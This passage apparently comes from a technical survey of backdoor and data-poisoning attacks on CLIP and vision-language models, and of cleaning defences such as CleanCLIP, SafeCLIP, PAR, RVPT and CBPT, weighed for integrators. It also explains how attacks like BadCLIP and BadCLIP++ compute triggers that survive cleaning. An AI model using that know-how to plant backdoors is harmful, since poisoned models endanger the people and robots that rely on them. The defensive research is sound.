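CleanCLIP assumes that its fine-tuning data contains no poisoned pairs, which is hard to guarantee for 100,000 pairs from the web. A random sample of that size from a collection with 0.05% poison would contain about 50 poisoned pairs, and a filter that caught 90% of them would leave about five.

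Verma and colleagues tested that situation by putting five poisoned pairs into the 100,000. The models trained with the contrastive loss alone kept their accuracy, but their ASR now fell only to between 30% and 50%. The model trained with both losses on 6 million pairs reached an ASR of 5% only after losing about 80% of its accuracy. The one trained on 3 million pairs had no checkpoint with an ASR below 90%. That last result may overstate the problem, because the team tried only eight learning rates in this run, none above 0.00003, whereas they had tried rates up to 0.004 with fully clean data.

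The linear model from the first section suggests why even a few poisoned pairs matter. Clean images do not directly change the trigger's weight b, but a poisoned pair shifts it in the attacker's favour every time training reaches that pair. Five pairs over 20 passes give 100 such shifts, which nothing directly opposes.

Photographs that an integrator's own staff took and captioned are unlikely to pair the attacker's trigger with a false caption. But an integrator that adds pairs from public collections to get enough data takes on the risk of poisoned pairs again.

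### When to stop

An integrator that runs CleanCLIP has to decide how long to train without being able to measure the ASR. When models had been trained with the contrastive loss alone, the runs that Verma and colleagues plotted kept high accuracy while the ASR fell smoothly and then leveled off, so an integrator could train for as long as its budget allowed and keep the last checkpoint.

The models trained with both losses behaved less predictably. The best checkpoint came partway through the run, and further training sometimes lowered the accuracy and raised the ASR again. An integrator can measure clean accuracy but not the ASR, and the checkpoints with a low ASR were the ones that had lost accuracy. An integrator that kept the most accurate checkpoint would therefore probably keep the backdoor as well.

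### Does self-supervision implant the backdoor more firmly?

Verma and colleagues conclude that the stronger training objective also implants the poison more strongly. They first tested a simpler explanation, that CleanCLIP fails on these models because it reuses losses the models were already trained on. This is plausible because further training on a familiar loss changes the weights little.

To test the simpler explanation, they added a third loss that the models had not been trained with before. It trained the vision encoder to sort the cleaning images into 1,000 groups. In one version the groups came from clustering the encoder's own embeddings, and in another from labels that SigLIP, a much more accurate model, gave the images. Neither version removed the backdoor. This counts against the simpler explanation, although the training still included the two losses the models had already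 been trained with.

A heavy penalty on large weights also failed, as did shrinking all the weights and adding noise before cleaning. Giving the self-supervised loss up to eight times its usual weight failed too, with no clear trend. Training for up to 100 passes instead of 20 helped, reducing the loss of accuracy on the 6-million-pair model from 45% to about 24%.

The run with twice the cleaning data, 200,000 pairs, had a loss of about 90%. More clean data should not make cleaning worse, so a likelier cause is that this run skipped the learning rates between 0.0001 and 0.001, where the main search had tried four values. The measured loss therefore depends partly on how finely someone searches, and a more thorough search might reduce the 45% loss too.

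How well do the data support the explanation? The pattern itself is consistent, since the models with self-supervision did worse in all five comparisons. The cause is less certain:

- The experiments have no separate measure of how firmly a backdoor is implanted. Before cleaning, the models with self-supervision had a slightly lower ASR than the others, and in the case of OpenAI's CLIP a clearly lower one (90% against 99%). "Stronger" here only means harder to remove.
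- The two groups also differed in batch size, 128 pairs with self-supervision and 256 without. The first group therefore had twice as many weight updates per pass over the poisoned data.
- The team took the contrastive models at their peak accuracy, but took the others at whatever point their accuracy matched. The two groups may have been at different stages of training.

*Better Safe than Sorry* (Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman, 2024) suggests a mechanism that would fit. Triggered images all share the same patch, so a self-supervised loss on poisoned data can gather them into one cluster. The contrastive loss can then associate that cluster with the attacker's captions more easily than it could scattered images. This would also explain why Bansal and colleagues found the combined loss so ineffective when they used it from the start of training on poisoned data. Nobody has yet looked for such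 clusters in the models that CleanCLIP failed to clean.

Verma and colleagues advise developers to pre-train with the contrastive loss alone and accept slightly lower accuracy, so that someone can clean the model later. Their results for the vision transformer and for OpenAI's CLIP weaken this advice, because cleaning those models considerably reduced accuracy whether or not pre-training included self-supervision. An integrator can't choose the pre-training losses but can look up which ones the developer used. If they included self-supervision, CleanCLIP is unlikely to work well.

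### RoCLIP: breaking up the pairs during training

The alternative is to prevent the backdoor from forming. *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman, 2023) introduced the first method for this, RoCLIP. On every third pass over the data, RoCLIP pairs each image with the caption most similar to it in a large, changing pool from the dataset, instead of with its own caption. A photograph of a worker is usually paired with another caption about workers, so ordinary learning continues. A photograph of a worker with the sticker is usually paired with such a caption too, instead of the attacker's caption about an empty aisle. RoCLIP also distorts the images and captions, much as CleanCLIP does.

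The team tested RoCLIP on 1 million pairs, 150 of which carried a visible patch. The backdoor's ASR fell from 78% to 0%. They also tested targeted poisoning, a related attack without a trigger, in which the attacker picks one image in advance and tries to make the model misclassify it. This attack succeeded on 15 of the 16 chosen images (93.75%) without a defence and on 2 (12.5%) with RoCLIP.

Much of the protection may come from the distortions. In a smaller test on 100,000 pairs, the distortions alone reduced the backdoor's ASR from 42.3% to 0.33% and gave better accuracy than the full method. They were less effective against targeted poisoning, which still succeeded on 12.5% of the images until the team added the caption pool.

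### SafeCLIP: sorting the pairs first

SafeCLIP, which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2024, tries to keep poisoned pairs out of the contrastive loss. (Safe-CLIP, with a hyphen, is an unrelated method for removing unsafe content from CLIP.) SafeCLIP has to separate poisoned pairs from clean ones early, because in ordinary CLIP training with 0.01% of the data poisoned, a single pass over the data made the poisoned pairs look as well matched as the clean ones.

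Suppose the training data contains a photograph of a worker and a sticker, with the caption "an empty aisle". SafeCLIP handles it as follows:

1. **Warm-up within each modality.** For five passes, the image encoder trains only on images and the text encoder only on captions. The photograph moves towards other photographs of workers, and the caption towards other captions about empty aisles. To keep triggered images from clustering around their shared patch, SafeCLIP does not pair an image's altered copy with the image itself. It pairs the copy with the image's nearest neighbour in a changing pool.
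2. **A gentle contrastive pass.** The model trains once on all the pairs with CLIP's usual loss, at a hundredth of the normal learning rate. This is enough to link large groups, such as photographs of workers and captions about workers, but too little to join an odd pair.
3. **Sorting.** SafeCLIP computes the cosine similarity s between the image and caption of each pair. It then fits two bell curves to all these values, one for poorly matched pairs and one for well-matched pairs.
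4. **Main training.** The contrastive loss applies only to the trusted pairs. The images and captions of the remaining pairs still train the model, but separately, with the single-modality loss. After each pass SafeCLIP ranks all pairs again and enlarges the trusted set by 1% of the data.

In the third step, the probability that a pair belongs to the well-matched curve is

p(s) = π₂ N(s; μ₂, σ₂²) / [ π₁ N(s; μ₁, σ₁²) + π₂ N(s; μ₂, σ₂²) ]

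where N is the height of a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and π₁ and π₂ are the shares of pairs under the two curves. A pair joins the trusted set if p is above 0.9. With 1 million pairs, 11.4% of them qualified, and the share of poison fell from 0.05% in the full data to 0.000375% in the trusted set. That is less than one of the 500 poisoned pairs, so the figure is presumably an average over several runs.

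The amount of warm-up strongly affects how many poisoned pairs enter the trusted set. With the standard recipe, which includes one gentle contrastive pass, 0.09% of them did. Without that pass the figure was 12.28%, because images and captions were not yet aligned well enough for their similarity to be informative. With two passes it was 6.8%, because the model had already started to learn the poisoned pairs.

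### Results, and later tests

Yang and colleagues trained models with a ResNet-50 image encoder on four datasets, from about 80,000 pairs to 3 million. They poisoned 0.05% of the pairs for targeted poisoning and BadNet, and 0.15% for the other backdoors. On 3 million pairs the attack success rates were:

| Attack | No defence | RoCLIP | SafeCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted poisoning | 93.75% | 0% | 0% |
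| BadNet | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Blended | 100% | 0% | 0.3% |
| WaNet | 96% | 0% | 0% |
| Label-consistent | 58.3% | 0% | 0% |

SafeCLIP did worst on the smaller datasets, where the Blended trigger still had an attack success rate (ASR) of 2% on one and 5% on another. With a vision transformer, the ASR was 0% for both attacks tested.

RoCLIP stops these attacks nearly as well, so SafeCLIP's advantage is mostly in accuracy. Averaged over ten image-classification datasets, SafeCLIP's zero-shot accuracy was 0.9 percentage points above that of ordinary CLIP, and RoCLIP's was 9.7 points below. The comparison somewhat disadvantages RoCLIP, which trained for 24 passes while the other models trained for 48. The team gave RoCLIP fewer passes because its ASR rises with longer training. SafeCLIP adds about 30% to the training time.

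Yang and colleagues tested SafeCLIP on at most 3 million pairs, while OpenAI's CLIP trained on 400 million. In these tests, the sorting worked better with more data, which is encouraging for larger datasets, but less well with more poison. When 0.5% of the pairs were poisoned, the warm-up no longer separated most of them from the clean pairs, although the one backdoor result at that rate was still 0%. Yang and colleagues say that a small set of known clean pairs would let SafeCLIP handle much higher poisoning rates.

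Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) had less success with SafeCLIP. In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, they measured an ASR of 0% for a patch trigger, as the original paper did, but 53.6% for a blended trigger and 100% for targeted poisoning, where the original paper reported 0.3% and 0%. The gap suggests that SafeCLIP depends on details of the attack or the training that the original tests did not vary, which makes the original's low ASRs hard to rely on except for patches. For a warehouse robot, patches are the most practical threat. Targeted poisoning matters less, because a moving camera almost never captures the exact image the attacker chose.

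A newer attack often succeeds against both CleanCLIP and SafeCLIP. In *ToxicTextCLIP*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) poisoned the training data with captions written to read like natural descriptions of the attacker's target. In one test, the trigger was a sentence added to a text search, and the attack succeeded if the top-ranked image belonged to the attacker's class. With models trained on 1 million pairs, it succeeded 98.7% of the time without a defence, 86.6% after CleanCLIP and 61.0% with SafeCLIP. The models trained for only 10 passes through the data, where SafeCLIP's developers used 48, so the test may understate SafeCLIP's protection. A text trigger is a smaller danger to an integrator that writes its own label captions than to one that lets users type queries.

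Researchers disagree about SafeCLIP's drawbacks. BadCLIP++, a 2026 successor to *BadCLIP*, says SafeCLIP removes backdoors almost completely, but "at an impractically high cost". It also reports an ASR of 97% to 100% for its own attack under strong defences of this type. According to *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment* (2025), SafeCLIP harms the model's performance because only the trusted pairs teach it to match images with text. That is a reasonable worry early in training, but in the original tests the damage had largely disappeared by the end, when the trusted set had grown to cover much of the data.

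Huang and colleagues propose that developers search the dataset for poison and delete it. They found that poisoned images lie in much sparser regions of a poisoned model's embedding space than clean images do. Standard outlier detectors can therefore find them by comparing an image's distance to its nearest neighbours with those neighbours' distances to their own. Checking 3 million pairs took under 15 minutes on four GPUs. In Conceptual Captions 3M, the dataset behind most of the experiments above, they found a backdoor that no attacker seems to have planted, and a popular open model from the OpenCLIP project had learned it. Here too, the defence is weaker against a newer attack, BadCLIP++, and one of these detectors caught only 68% of its poisoned samples.

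### What an integrator can take from SafeCLIP

SafeCLIP cannot repair a finished checkpoint. It identifies poisoned pairs by their low similarity, which lasts only until the model learns them. In a backdoored model that an integrator downloads, the trigger and the attacker's captions already lie close together. The integrator also lacks the original training data, so it has no poisoned pairs to separate out. Applying SafeCLIP's losses to its own clean images would combine a contrastive and a self-supervised loss, which is roughly what CleanCLIP does.

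The idea is more useful when the integrator doesn't trust its fine-tuning data, for example because it bought captioned warehouse photographs from a supplier or collected them from the web. The integrator can score how well each image matches its caption, or a caption made from its label, and set aside the pairs that match badly. An earlier defence did this with a clean CLIP model. Yang and colleagues note that the right cut-off score varies with the attack and is hard to choose in advance.

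The model that scores the pairs should have a different origin from the model that the integrator is fine-tuning. If the scoring model has the same backdoor that the poisoned data plants, it will rate the poisoned pairs as excellent matches. Even a clean scoring model would probably accept label-consistent poisoned pairs, because their captions are correct.

A site dataset may also be too small for SafeCLIP's full procedure. With 100,000 pairs, only about 6% qualified as trusted after the warm-up, and the same share of 3,000 photographs would be fewer than 200. Scoring the pairs with an existing model avoids this problem because that model has already learned to match images with text. It could also remove some stray poisoned pairs, like the five that weakened CleanCLIP in testing. But filtering the new data does not remove a backdoor that came with the downloaded model.

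## Triggers designed to survive cleaning, and the methods that followed CleanCLIP

Most of the attacks on CLIP described so far use a standard pattern, such as a square of noise, and rely on training to connect it with the target. An attacker who has a copy of the model can instead compute a pattern suited to that model, as Liang, Zhu and colleagues did in *BadCLIP* (CVPR 2024). After CleanCLIP, their trigger still had an ASR of 89.6%, compared with 17.1% for the ordinary noise patch in the same tests.

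Several later cleansing methods do better against BadCLIP. Two of them need only 16 labelled images per class, which most integrators could supply.

### Why BadCLIP resists clean training

To respond to a patch of noise, the encoder has to learn to embed any image containing the patch near the target's captions, instead of where the image's content would place it. In BadCLIP, the attacker starts from the clean model and looks for a patch that already moves image embeddings towards those of the target's captions and of real photographs of the target. Poisoned training then has to change the weights only slightly to complete the link between the patch and the target.

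Clean data does little to undo such a link. Liang and colleagues reason that fine-tuning removes a backdoor when the clean pairs contradict what the model learned from the poisoned ones. Here the clean pairs contradict little of it, because the triggered images lie close to true examples of the target.

In the linear model from the first section, the sticker had its own weight, b, which training on clean images never changed. A BadCLIP trigger instead works through w, the weights for ordinary features. Suppose that w now gives the score for "empty aisle", and that the sticker adds a vector u to the features of any image. The sticker then changes the score by w·u. Because u resembles the features of real empty aisles, training on any correctly captioned photograph of an empty aisle tends to raise w·u. Fine-tuning changes w, but it can't lower w·u much without making the model worse at recognising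 empty aisles.

The team planted each backdoor in OpenAI's CLIP with as much poisoned data as Bansal and colleagues used, then cleaned the model with 100,000 pairs.

| Attack | No cleaning | Plain fine-tuning | CleanCLIP | CleanCLIP with SBU Captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 96.3% | 64.5% | 17.1% | 10.5% |
| TrojanVQA | 98.2% | 84.5% | 44.3% | 49.0% |
| BadCLIP | 98.8% | 92.5% | 89.6% | 87.2% |

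The backdoor survived CleanCLIP best when the trigger patch was computed to match both the target's captions and photographs of the target. That patch had an ASR of 87.6% after cleaning, compared with 74.5% for one matched only to captions and 65.2% for one matched only to photographs. Choosing the images to poison more carefully added another two percentage points.

BadCLIP also survives when an integrator freezes the encoder and trains a new classifier on top. In the BadCLIP paper's test with 50,000 labelled ImageNet images, BadCLIP's ASR was 99.1%, while the other five attacks were each below 0.2%. The CleanCLIP paper reported a much higher ASR of 89.8% for BadNet, perhaps because its model had learned the backdoor throughout pre-training. Running CleanCLIP before training the classifier reduced BadCLIP's ASR only to 66.4%.

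BadCLIP requires access to the model's weights, which anyone can get when the model is public. Liang and colleagues mostly consider an attacker who tampers with a finished model and republishes it, but they point out that an attacker could also put the same poisoned pairs into someone else's training data.

Two CVPR 2024 papers describe attacks named BadCLIP. All the BadCLIP figures here are for the attack by Liang and colleagues. The other attack, from *BadCLIP: Trigger-Aware Prompt Learning for Backdoor Attacks on CLIP* by Bai, Gao and colleagues, plants the backdoor during prompt learning, when a user adapts CLIP by training a few extra input vectors. It also changes the text features when the trigger is present. An integrator cannot use results for one attack to judge the other.

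### Stripes and printed words

A backdoor may survive CleanCLIP without a specially computed trigger. In *Perturb and Recover* (2024, later in the Findings track of CVPR 2026), Singh, Croce and Hein argue that CleanCLIP works mainly on triggers that resemble its own image alterations. If those alterations include something like random noise, the encoder learns to ignore noise, so a noise trigger stops working. Stripes or printed words remain visible after the alterations, so the encoder doesn't learn to ignore them.

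To test this, the team replaced the noise in the BadNet and Blended attacks with simple structured patterns: coloured stripes one pixel wide, faint triangles, and the word "Watermarked" in red. They poisoned OpenAI's CLIP with each trigger, then cleaned the poisoned model with 250,000 pairs, using either CleanCLIP or their own method, PAR.

| Trigger | No cleaning | CleanCLIP | PAR |
|---|---|---|---|
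| Noise patch (BadNet) | 99.2% | 14.2% | 6.3% |
| Striped patch | 99.8% | 62.3% | 42.4% |
| Noise over the whole image (Blended) | 99.4% | 19.5% | 0% |
| Stripes over the whole image | 95.6% | 61.8% | 0.1% |
| Triangles over the whole image | 85.7% | 48.7% | 10.3% |
| Overlaid text | 95.6% | 42.4% | 18.1% |
| BadCLIP | 98.8% | 40.1% | 30.4% |

Clean accuracy fell from about 57–59% to about 53–54% with either method.

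A further experiment directly supports the explanation. When the team added stripes to CleanCLIP's alterations, the ASR of the whole-image stripes fell from 61.8% to 0.1%, but the ASR of the overlaid text fell only from 42.4% to 34.6%. Each kind of trigger seems to need its own matching alteration, but the integrator does not know which trigger was used.

Singh and colleagues go further and conclude that CleanCLIP's self-supervised loss contributes nothing to the cleaning. They raised the weight of that loss as high as 1,000, and the ASR of the striped patch stayed about the same. Raising the learning rate from 0.00001 to 0.00002 and then 0.00003 reduced the ASR from 89.1% to 62.3% and then 16.8%, but clean accuracy also fell, from 55.5% to 53.0% and then 49.8%. In their view, CleanCLIP removes this backdoor only by damaging the model in general.

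That is convincing for stripes, but the self-supervised loss worked well in the paper's own experiment with added stripes, where the alterations matched the trigger. In the earlier experiments, CleanCLIP also removed far more of the BadNet and Blended backdoors than plain fine-tuning did.

### PAR: perturb and recover

PAR avoids guessing at the trigger. It keeps a frozen copy of the poisoned model and trains the model away from that copy, while the ordinary contrastive loss restores its performance. For a batch of B clean images, the distance from the poisoned image encoder is

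S_I = (1/B) Σ_j ‖I_j − I_j^P‖² = 2 − (2/B) Σ_j cos(I_j, I_j^P)

where I_j is the current embedding of image j and I_j^P is its embedding in the poisoned model. S_T is the same quantity for captions. The loss is

L_PAR = L_CLIP − ½ ( [S_I ≤ τ] · S_I + [S_T ≤ τ] · S_T )

where a square bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 if it does not.

Early in training, the second term dominates and drives both encoders away from their poisoned state. The contrastive loss rises sharply because images and captions no longer match well. Once a distance exceeds τ, its term switches off, and L_CLIP restores the match using clean pairs alone. If the model drifts back towards its poisoned state, the term switches on again. The team set τ to 2.15, so the average image's new embedding ends up at slightly more than a right angle to its old one.

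Distance from the poisoned model does not guarantee that the backdoor is gone. L_CLIP depends only on the angles between image and caption embeddings. If training reversed the sign of every number in every embedding, both distances would reach their maximum of 4, but every image-caption similarity would stay the same, including the one between the trigger and the attacker's target. Training evidently does not reach this solution, since the ASR falls, but the evidence for PAR has to come from experiments rather than from the form of its loss.

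PAR clearly outperformed CleanCLIP in the experiments, though part of its advantage comes from its learning-rate schedule. When PAR used CleanCLIP's schedule, the ASR was 51.5% instead of 42.4% for the striped patch, and 25.4% instead of 0.1% for the whole-image stripes. PAR also alters images lightly by adding noise and cutting out small squares. Without the noise, the ASR for the whole-image stripes was 18.7%. The ASR for the striped patch had a standard deviation of about 6 points over three runs.

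For the smaller encoders, the striped patch was the hardest trigger to remove. With ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, the patch's attack success rate (ASR) was 86.8% after CleanCLIP and 50.1% after PAR. With the larger ViT-L/14, PAR reduced the rate to 0%, but clean accuracy dropped from 73.5% to 65.8%.

Running PAR as a precaution lowers accuracy by a similar amount even if the model was never poisoned. On a clean CLIP model, PAR lowered ImageNet accuracy from 59.6% to 54.3%. It also changes the embeddings so much that anything trained on the old ones, such as the adapter of a generative VLM, would probably need retraining.

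### Cleaning with synthetic pairs

Like CleanCLIP, PAR works best with a lot of data. The ASR of the striped patch was 76.8% with 50,000 real pairs, 56.0% with 100,000, and 42.4% with 250,000.

Clean pairs are costly to collect, so Singh and colleagues also tried SynthCLIP, a public collection of artificial captions and matching pictures from a text-to-image model. For the poisoned ViT-B/32 the results were better than with real data:

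| Clean data for PAR | Striped patch: accuracy | Striped patch: ASR | Overlaid text: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250,000 real pairs | 54.4% | 50.1% | 37.3% |
| 250,000 synthetic pairs | 50.0% | 15.9% | 5.9% |
| 500,000 synthetic pairs | 48.0% | 3.7% | 5.2% |

Some of the improvement may just reflect greater damage to the model, since its accuracy on ImageNet fell too. However, the model remained almost as good at finding the right caption for a photograph, so the damage was not general. An integrator could generate pictures in the same way, and an attacker would have much less opportunity to poison them than image-caption pairs on the web.

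PAR still works, but less well, when the real data used for cleaning contains a few poisoned images. With 50 poisoned images among the 250,000 clean ones, the ASR of the whole-image stripes after cleaning was 10.7% instead of 0.1%.

### CleanerCLIP and ABD

Xun, Liang and colleagues (2024) argue in *CleanerCLIP* that swapping and deleting words, as CleanCLIP does, changes a caption's meaning too little to break the link between BadCLIP's trigger and the target's text. Their method creates two new captions, one factual and one counterfactual, for each image in a sample of the clean data. For a photograph captioned "a worker in a yellow vest pushes a cart", the factual caption might be "worker pushes cart" and the counterfactual one "worker pushes piano". The replacement words come from a dictionary database and from ChatGPT. A loss added to CleanCLIP's pulls the image towards the factual caption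 and away from the counterfactual one.

In the team's tests, BadCLIP's ASR was 99.3% before cleaning, 69.9% after CleanCLIP and 17.9% after CleanerCLIP. Accuracy fell from 58.8% to 51.3%.

Two features of the test favoured CleanerCLIP. The team rewrote 3,000 captions in each pass for BadCLIP and 1,000 for the other attacks, because they knew BadCLIP was stronger. An integrator would not know which attack it faced, but it could always rewrite 3,000, since doing so barely affected accuracy. The team also cleaned the model with 500,000 pairs, apparently the original versions of those used in the attack. If so, the cleaning data contained the correct caption for every image the attacker had poisoned.

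Adversarial Backdoor Defense, or ABD (Kuang, Liang and colleagues, 2024), replaces CleanCLIP's ordinary distortions with adversarial examples, which are images with small changes computed to mislead the model. The idea is that a backdoored model treats these images much like triggered ones, so training it to handle them correctly should also weaken the trigger. ABD also fine-tunes the model on clean data. Singh and colleagues object that ABD assumes prior knowledge of the trigger, which would make it of little use to an integrator.

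*Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (2026) compares these methods against BadCLIP on ImageNet and reports an ASR of 61.1% after CleanCLIP, 49.6% after ABD, 30.4% after PAR and 19.9% after CleanerCLIP. The comparison seems to contain copying errors. PAR and CleanerCLIP each have the same ASR, to the second decimal, on two different datasets. The accuracy and ASR listed for TrojanVQA after CleanCLIP are also identical to those *Neural Antidote* reports for BadCLIP. The ABD figure may be right, but it is weak evidence by itself.

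### RVPT: a few labelled images of the integrator's own task

Repulsive visual prompt tuning, or RVPT, suits integrators better because it uses labelled images from their own task. In *Defending Multimodal Backdoored Models by Repulsive Visual Prompt Tuning*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) observe that CLIP's image embeddings are easy to disturb. They measured the cosine similarity between an image's embedding and that of a slightly altered copy, such as one with noise, blur or a trigger. In the deeper layers, the similarity was clearly lower for CLIP than for a vision transformer trained only on ImageNet labels. They attribute this to CLIP's training on a vast, mixed collection, which led it to encode many details irrelevant to any one task. A trigger can change the result through those details.

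RVPT trains the model to stop using them, without changing any of its original weights:

1. The integrator collects 16 correctly labelled images for each class.
2. From the fourth of the encoder's 12 layers onwards, RVPT adds 50 trainable vectors, called prompts, to the features that enter each layer. The layer processes them together with the features of the image, so they influence its output.
3. A classification loss, L_CE, rewards the prompted model for giving the right label.
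4. A feature-repelling loss, L_FR, rewards it for making its features differ from those of the unprompted model at each of these layers.

The total loss is

L = L_CE + α · L_FR,  L_FR = average over layers of cos(c_d, σ_d)

where c_d is the image's summary vector after layer d with the prompts, σ_d is the same vector in the original backdoored model, and α is 2. The prompted model can lower L_FR by discarding any feature, but discarding one that helps to tell the classes apart raises L_CE. What remains should be mostly the features the task needs. PAR uses a similar combination, since it also pushes the model away from its poisoned state while a second loss preserves performance.

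For ViT-B/32, the prompts contain 9 × 50 × 768 = 345,600 numbers, or 0.27% of the model's 126 million parameters. Tuning them on ImageNet took 45 minutes with 16,000 images, while CleanCLIP took almost four hours with 250,000 pairs.

Zhang and colleagues report that RVPT reduces BadCLIP's ASR "from 89.70% to 2.76%". The 89.70% figure is the ASR after CleanCLIP. Without any cleaning, it was 99.83%.

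| Treatment | BadNet: ASR | BadCLIP: ASR | BadCLIP: accuracy on triggered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 99.8% | 0.2% |
| CleanCLIP | 23.8% | 89.7% | 4.3% |
| New classifier on the frozen encoder | 3.1% | 99.7% | 5.6% |
| RVPT | 0.05% | 2.8% | 53.9% |

The last column also reflects wrong labels that ASR does not count. A CLIP model without a backdoor classified 55.3% of these images correctly, so RVPT restored nearly all of the lost accuracy. Accuracy on clean images stayed at about 62%.

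The repelling loss is essential. Ordinary prompt tuning, which uses the same kind of prompts but only the classification loss, left BadCLIP's ASR at 96.7%, because the classification loss on clean images does not penalize the model for responding to the trigger.

Several of the tests resemble an integrator's situation:

- **Few images.** One image per class nearly eliminated the BadNet and Blended backdoors. BadCLIP needed eight per class to get below 5%.
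- **A target missing from the labels.** When the team removed the attacker's target class from the tuning images, BadCLIP's ASR was 3.4%, hardly higher than before.
- **A narrow task.** On a dataset of 37 cat and dog breeds, with about 600 tuning images, RVPT reduced the ASR of BadNet, Blended and WaNet to between 0.3% and 1.6%. The team did not test BadCLIP on this dataset.
- **A larger encoder.** For ViT-L/14, the ASR of BadCLIP was 0.6% and accuracy fell by less than a point.

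RVPT would need 192 photographs for a warehouse with a dozen labels, so its data requirement is far more practical than that of methods that need hundreds of thousands of image-text pairs.

Its main disadvantage is that the tuned model keeps only the features needed for its tuning images, so it does worse on unusual ones. The team tuned CLIP on ImageNet and tested it on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because classifiers tend to get them wrong. The accuracy of the model with the BadCLIP backdoor fell from 30.8% to 16.8%, and the ASR was 12.8%, well above the 2.8% on ordinary images. For a robot, unusual images include a worker lying on the floor or half hidden by a pallet, and the integrator would have to include such scenes in its tuning images.

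RVPT also leaves the backdoor in the original weights, so anyone who removes the prompts, perhaps to adapt the model to a new site, restores the backdoored model.

The team also put a backdoored CLIP encoder into LLaVA-1.5. The attacker's target then appeared in 95.1% of the model's captions for triggered images. CleanCLIP reduced this to 23.0% and RVPT to 0%, but both made the captions worse. The 95.1% result contradicts Singh and colleagues, who state that a CLIP backdoor doesn't work in such a model because the text encoder is missing. That may be true of some triggers, but an integrator can't rely on it.

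### CBPT: moving the text instead

Class-wise backdoor prompt tuning (CBPT) freezes both encoders and changes only the text prompts. According to *Neural Antidote* (2025), it first simulates a trigger by computing small changes to clean images that push them towards an assumed backdoor class. It then trains a separate text prompt for each class so that the model still classifies the altered images correctly. It too uses 16 images per class.

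CBPT reduced BadCLIP's ASR from 98.8% to 0.5%, the lowest among these methods. It brought the ASR of all seven attacks in the paper below 1% without noticeably reducing clean accuracy on any of them.

CBPT leaves the image encoder unchanged, so an image with the trigger still has the same corrupted embedding. It only moves the class descriptions so that this embedding no longer lies closest to the attacker's target. This works when the integrator uses CLIP to choose among a fixed list of labels, but it cannot help a generative VLM or a robot policy that reuses the image encoder and discards the text encoder.

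### Different scores for the same baseline

Each of these papers compares its method with CleanCLIP, but they disagree about how well CleanCLIP does against BadCLIP.

| Source | Accuracy lost to CleanCLIP (points) | BadCLIP's ASR after CleanCLIP | ASR after the paper's own method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | 4.8 | 40.1% | 30.4% (PAR) |
| Xun and colleagues | 6.2 | 69.9% | 17.9% (CleanerCLIP) |
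| *BadCLIP* | 4.6 | 89.6% | – |
| Zhang and colleagues | 3.8 | 89.7% | 2.8% (RVPT) |
| *Neural Antidote* | 1.0 | 94.4% | 0.5% (CBPT) |

For BadNet the range is from 1.9% in the CleanerCLIP paper to 23.8% in the RVPT paper.

The experiments differ in several ways. Liang and colleagues cleaned with 100,000 pairs, Singh and colleagues with 250,000 and Xun and colleagues with 500,000. Zhang and colleagues used a vision transformer instead of a ResNet-50. The learning rate probably matters most, given how strongly it affected the results for the striped patch. The CleanCLIP run in *Neural Antidote* lowered accuracy by only one point and removed almost none of the backdoor, which suggests that its settings changed the model little.

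The first and third rows are the most informative to compare, because Singh and colleagues used the poisoned model that Liang and colleagues had published. Their cleaning reduced accuracy by almost the same amount but left less than half the ASR, mainly because they chose better training settings. They chose those settings on a model backdoored with the striped patch and reused them for every other attack, so they did not tune CleanCLIP to BadCLIP.

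Researchers who introduce an attack or a new defence have little incentive to find the best settings for CleanCLIP, so their papers probably overstate the improvements over it. The low ASRs for RVPT and CBPT do not depend on CleanCLIP's settings, but no independent team has yet reproduced them on the same poisoned models as PAR and CleanerCLIP.

### Attackers who know the defence

CleanCLIP did well until Liang and colleagues designed BadCLIP, an attack meant to survive fine-tuning. A newer method that stops BadCLIP has passed a harder test than CleanCLIP originally did. But Liang and colleagues did not know about newer methods such as PAR, RVPT and CBPT when they designed BadCLIP, so stopping it does not show that a method would stop an attack designed to survive that method.

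Of the newer methods, only PAR comes with a test of this kind. Singh and colleagues took a model that PAR had cleaned, poisoned it again and ran PAR a second time. They were concerned that moving away from the newly poisoned model might lead back to the original backdoored one, which also has a low contrastive loss. This did not happen, and the ASR fell from 98.0% to 0.1%. The test is limited because the trigger was the whole-image stripes, which PAR had already removed completely the first time, and the attacker did not adapt the trigger or the training to PAR. The two rounds of cleaning also reduced accuracy from 58.6% to 48.2%.

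The main experiments for CleanerCLIP, RVPT and CBPT test only existing attacks. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that RVPT may fail against new attack strategies. RVPT preserves the features the integrator's task needs, so a trigger that depends on those features should be the hardest for it to suppress. Of the six attacks in RVPT's main test, BadCLIP is the closest to such a trigger, and it had the highest ASR after RVPT, 2.8% compared with 0.11% or less for the others. CBPT depends on its simulated triggers resembling the real one, which an attacker could try to prevent.

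BadCLIP++, an attack designed to survive cleaning, reports an ASR above 99.9% under 19 defences, with a loss of clean accuracy below 0.8%. The attack keeps the poisoned weights in a flat region of the loss, where small changes to them have little effect. The paper also proves that, within a limited distance of those weights, the gradients of clean training and of the backdoor point in the same direction. Within that distance, G_bd · G_cl in the first section's formula is positive, so clean fine-tuning does not erode the backdoor.

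The proof no longer applies once training has moved the weights far enough, which is a reason to expect methods like PAR to work better than gentle fine-tuning.

BadCLIP++ uses a trigger that looks like a QR code, because people are used to seeing those on signs and packaging. On a warehouse box, it would draw less attention from staff than a sticker of coloured noise. In physical tests, the trigger succeeded 65% of the time.

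## Clean fine-tuning of LLaVA and Qwen3-VL

The cleansing methods for CLIP mostly work by repairing the match between images and captions. A generative VLM instead learns by predicting the words of an answer, so an integrator who fine-tunes one on clean data gives it more correct answers to imitate. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this removes the backdoors planted by six attacks. (This is a different team from the Yang and colleagues who developed SafeCLIP.) Plain fine-tuning was a baseline for the paper's main subject, OrthoPurify, a cleansing method that edits the weights directly.

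### Six backdoors in the adapter

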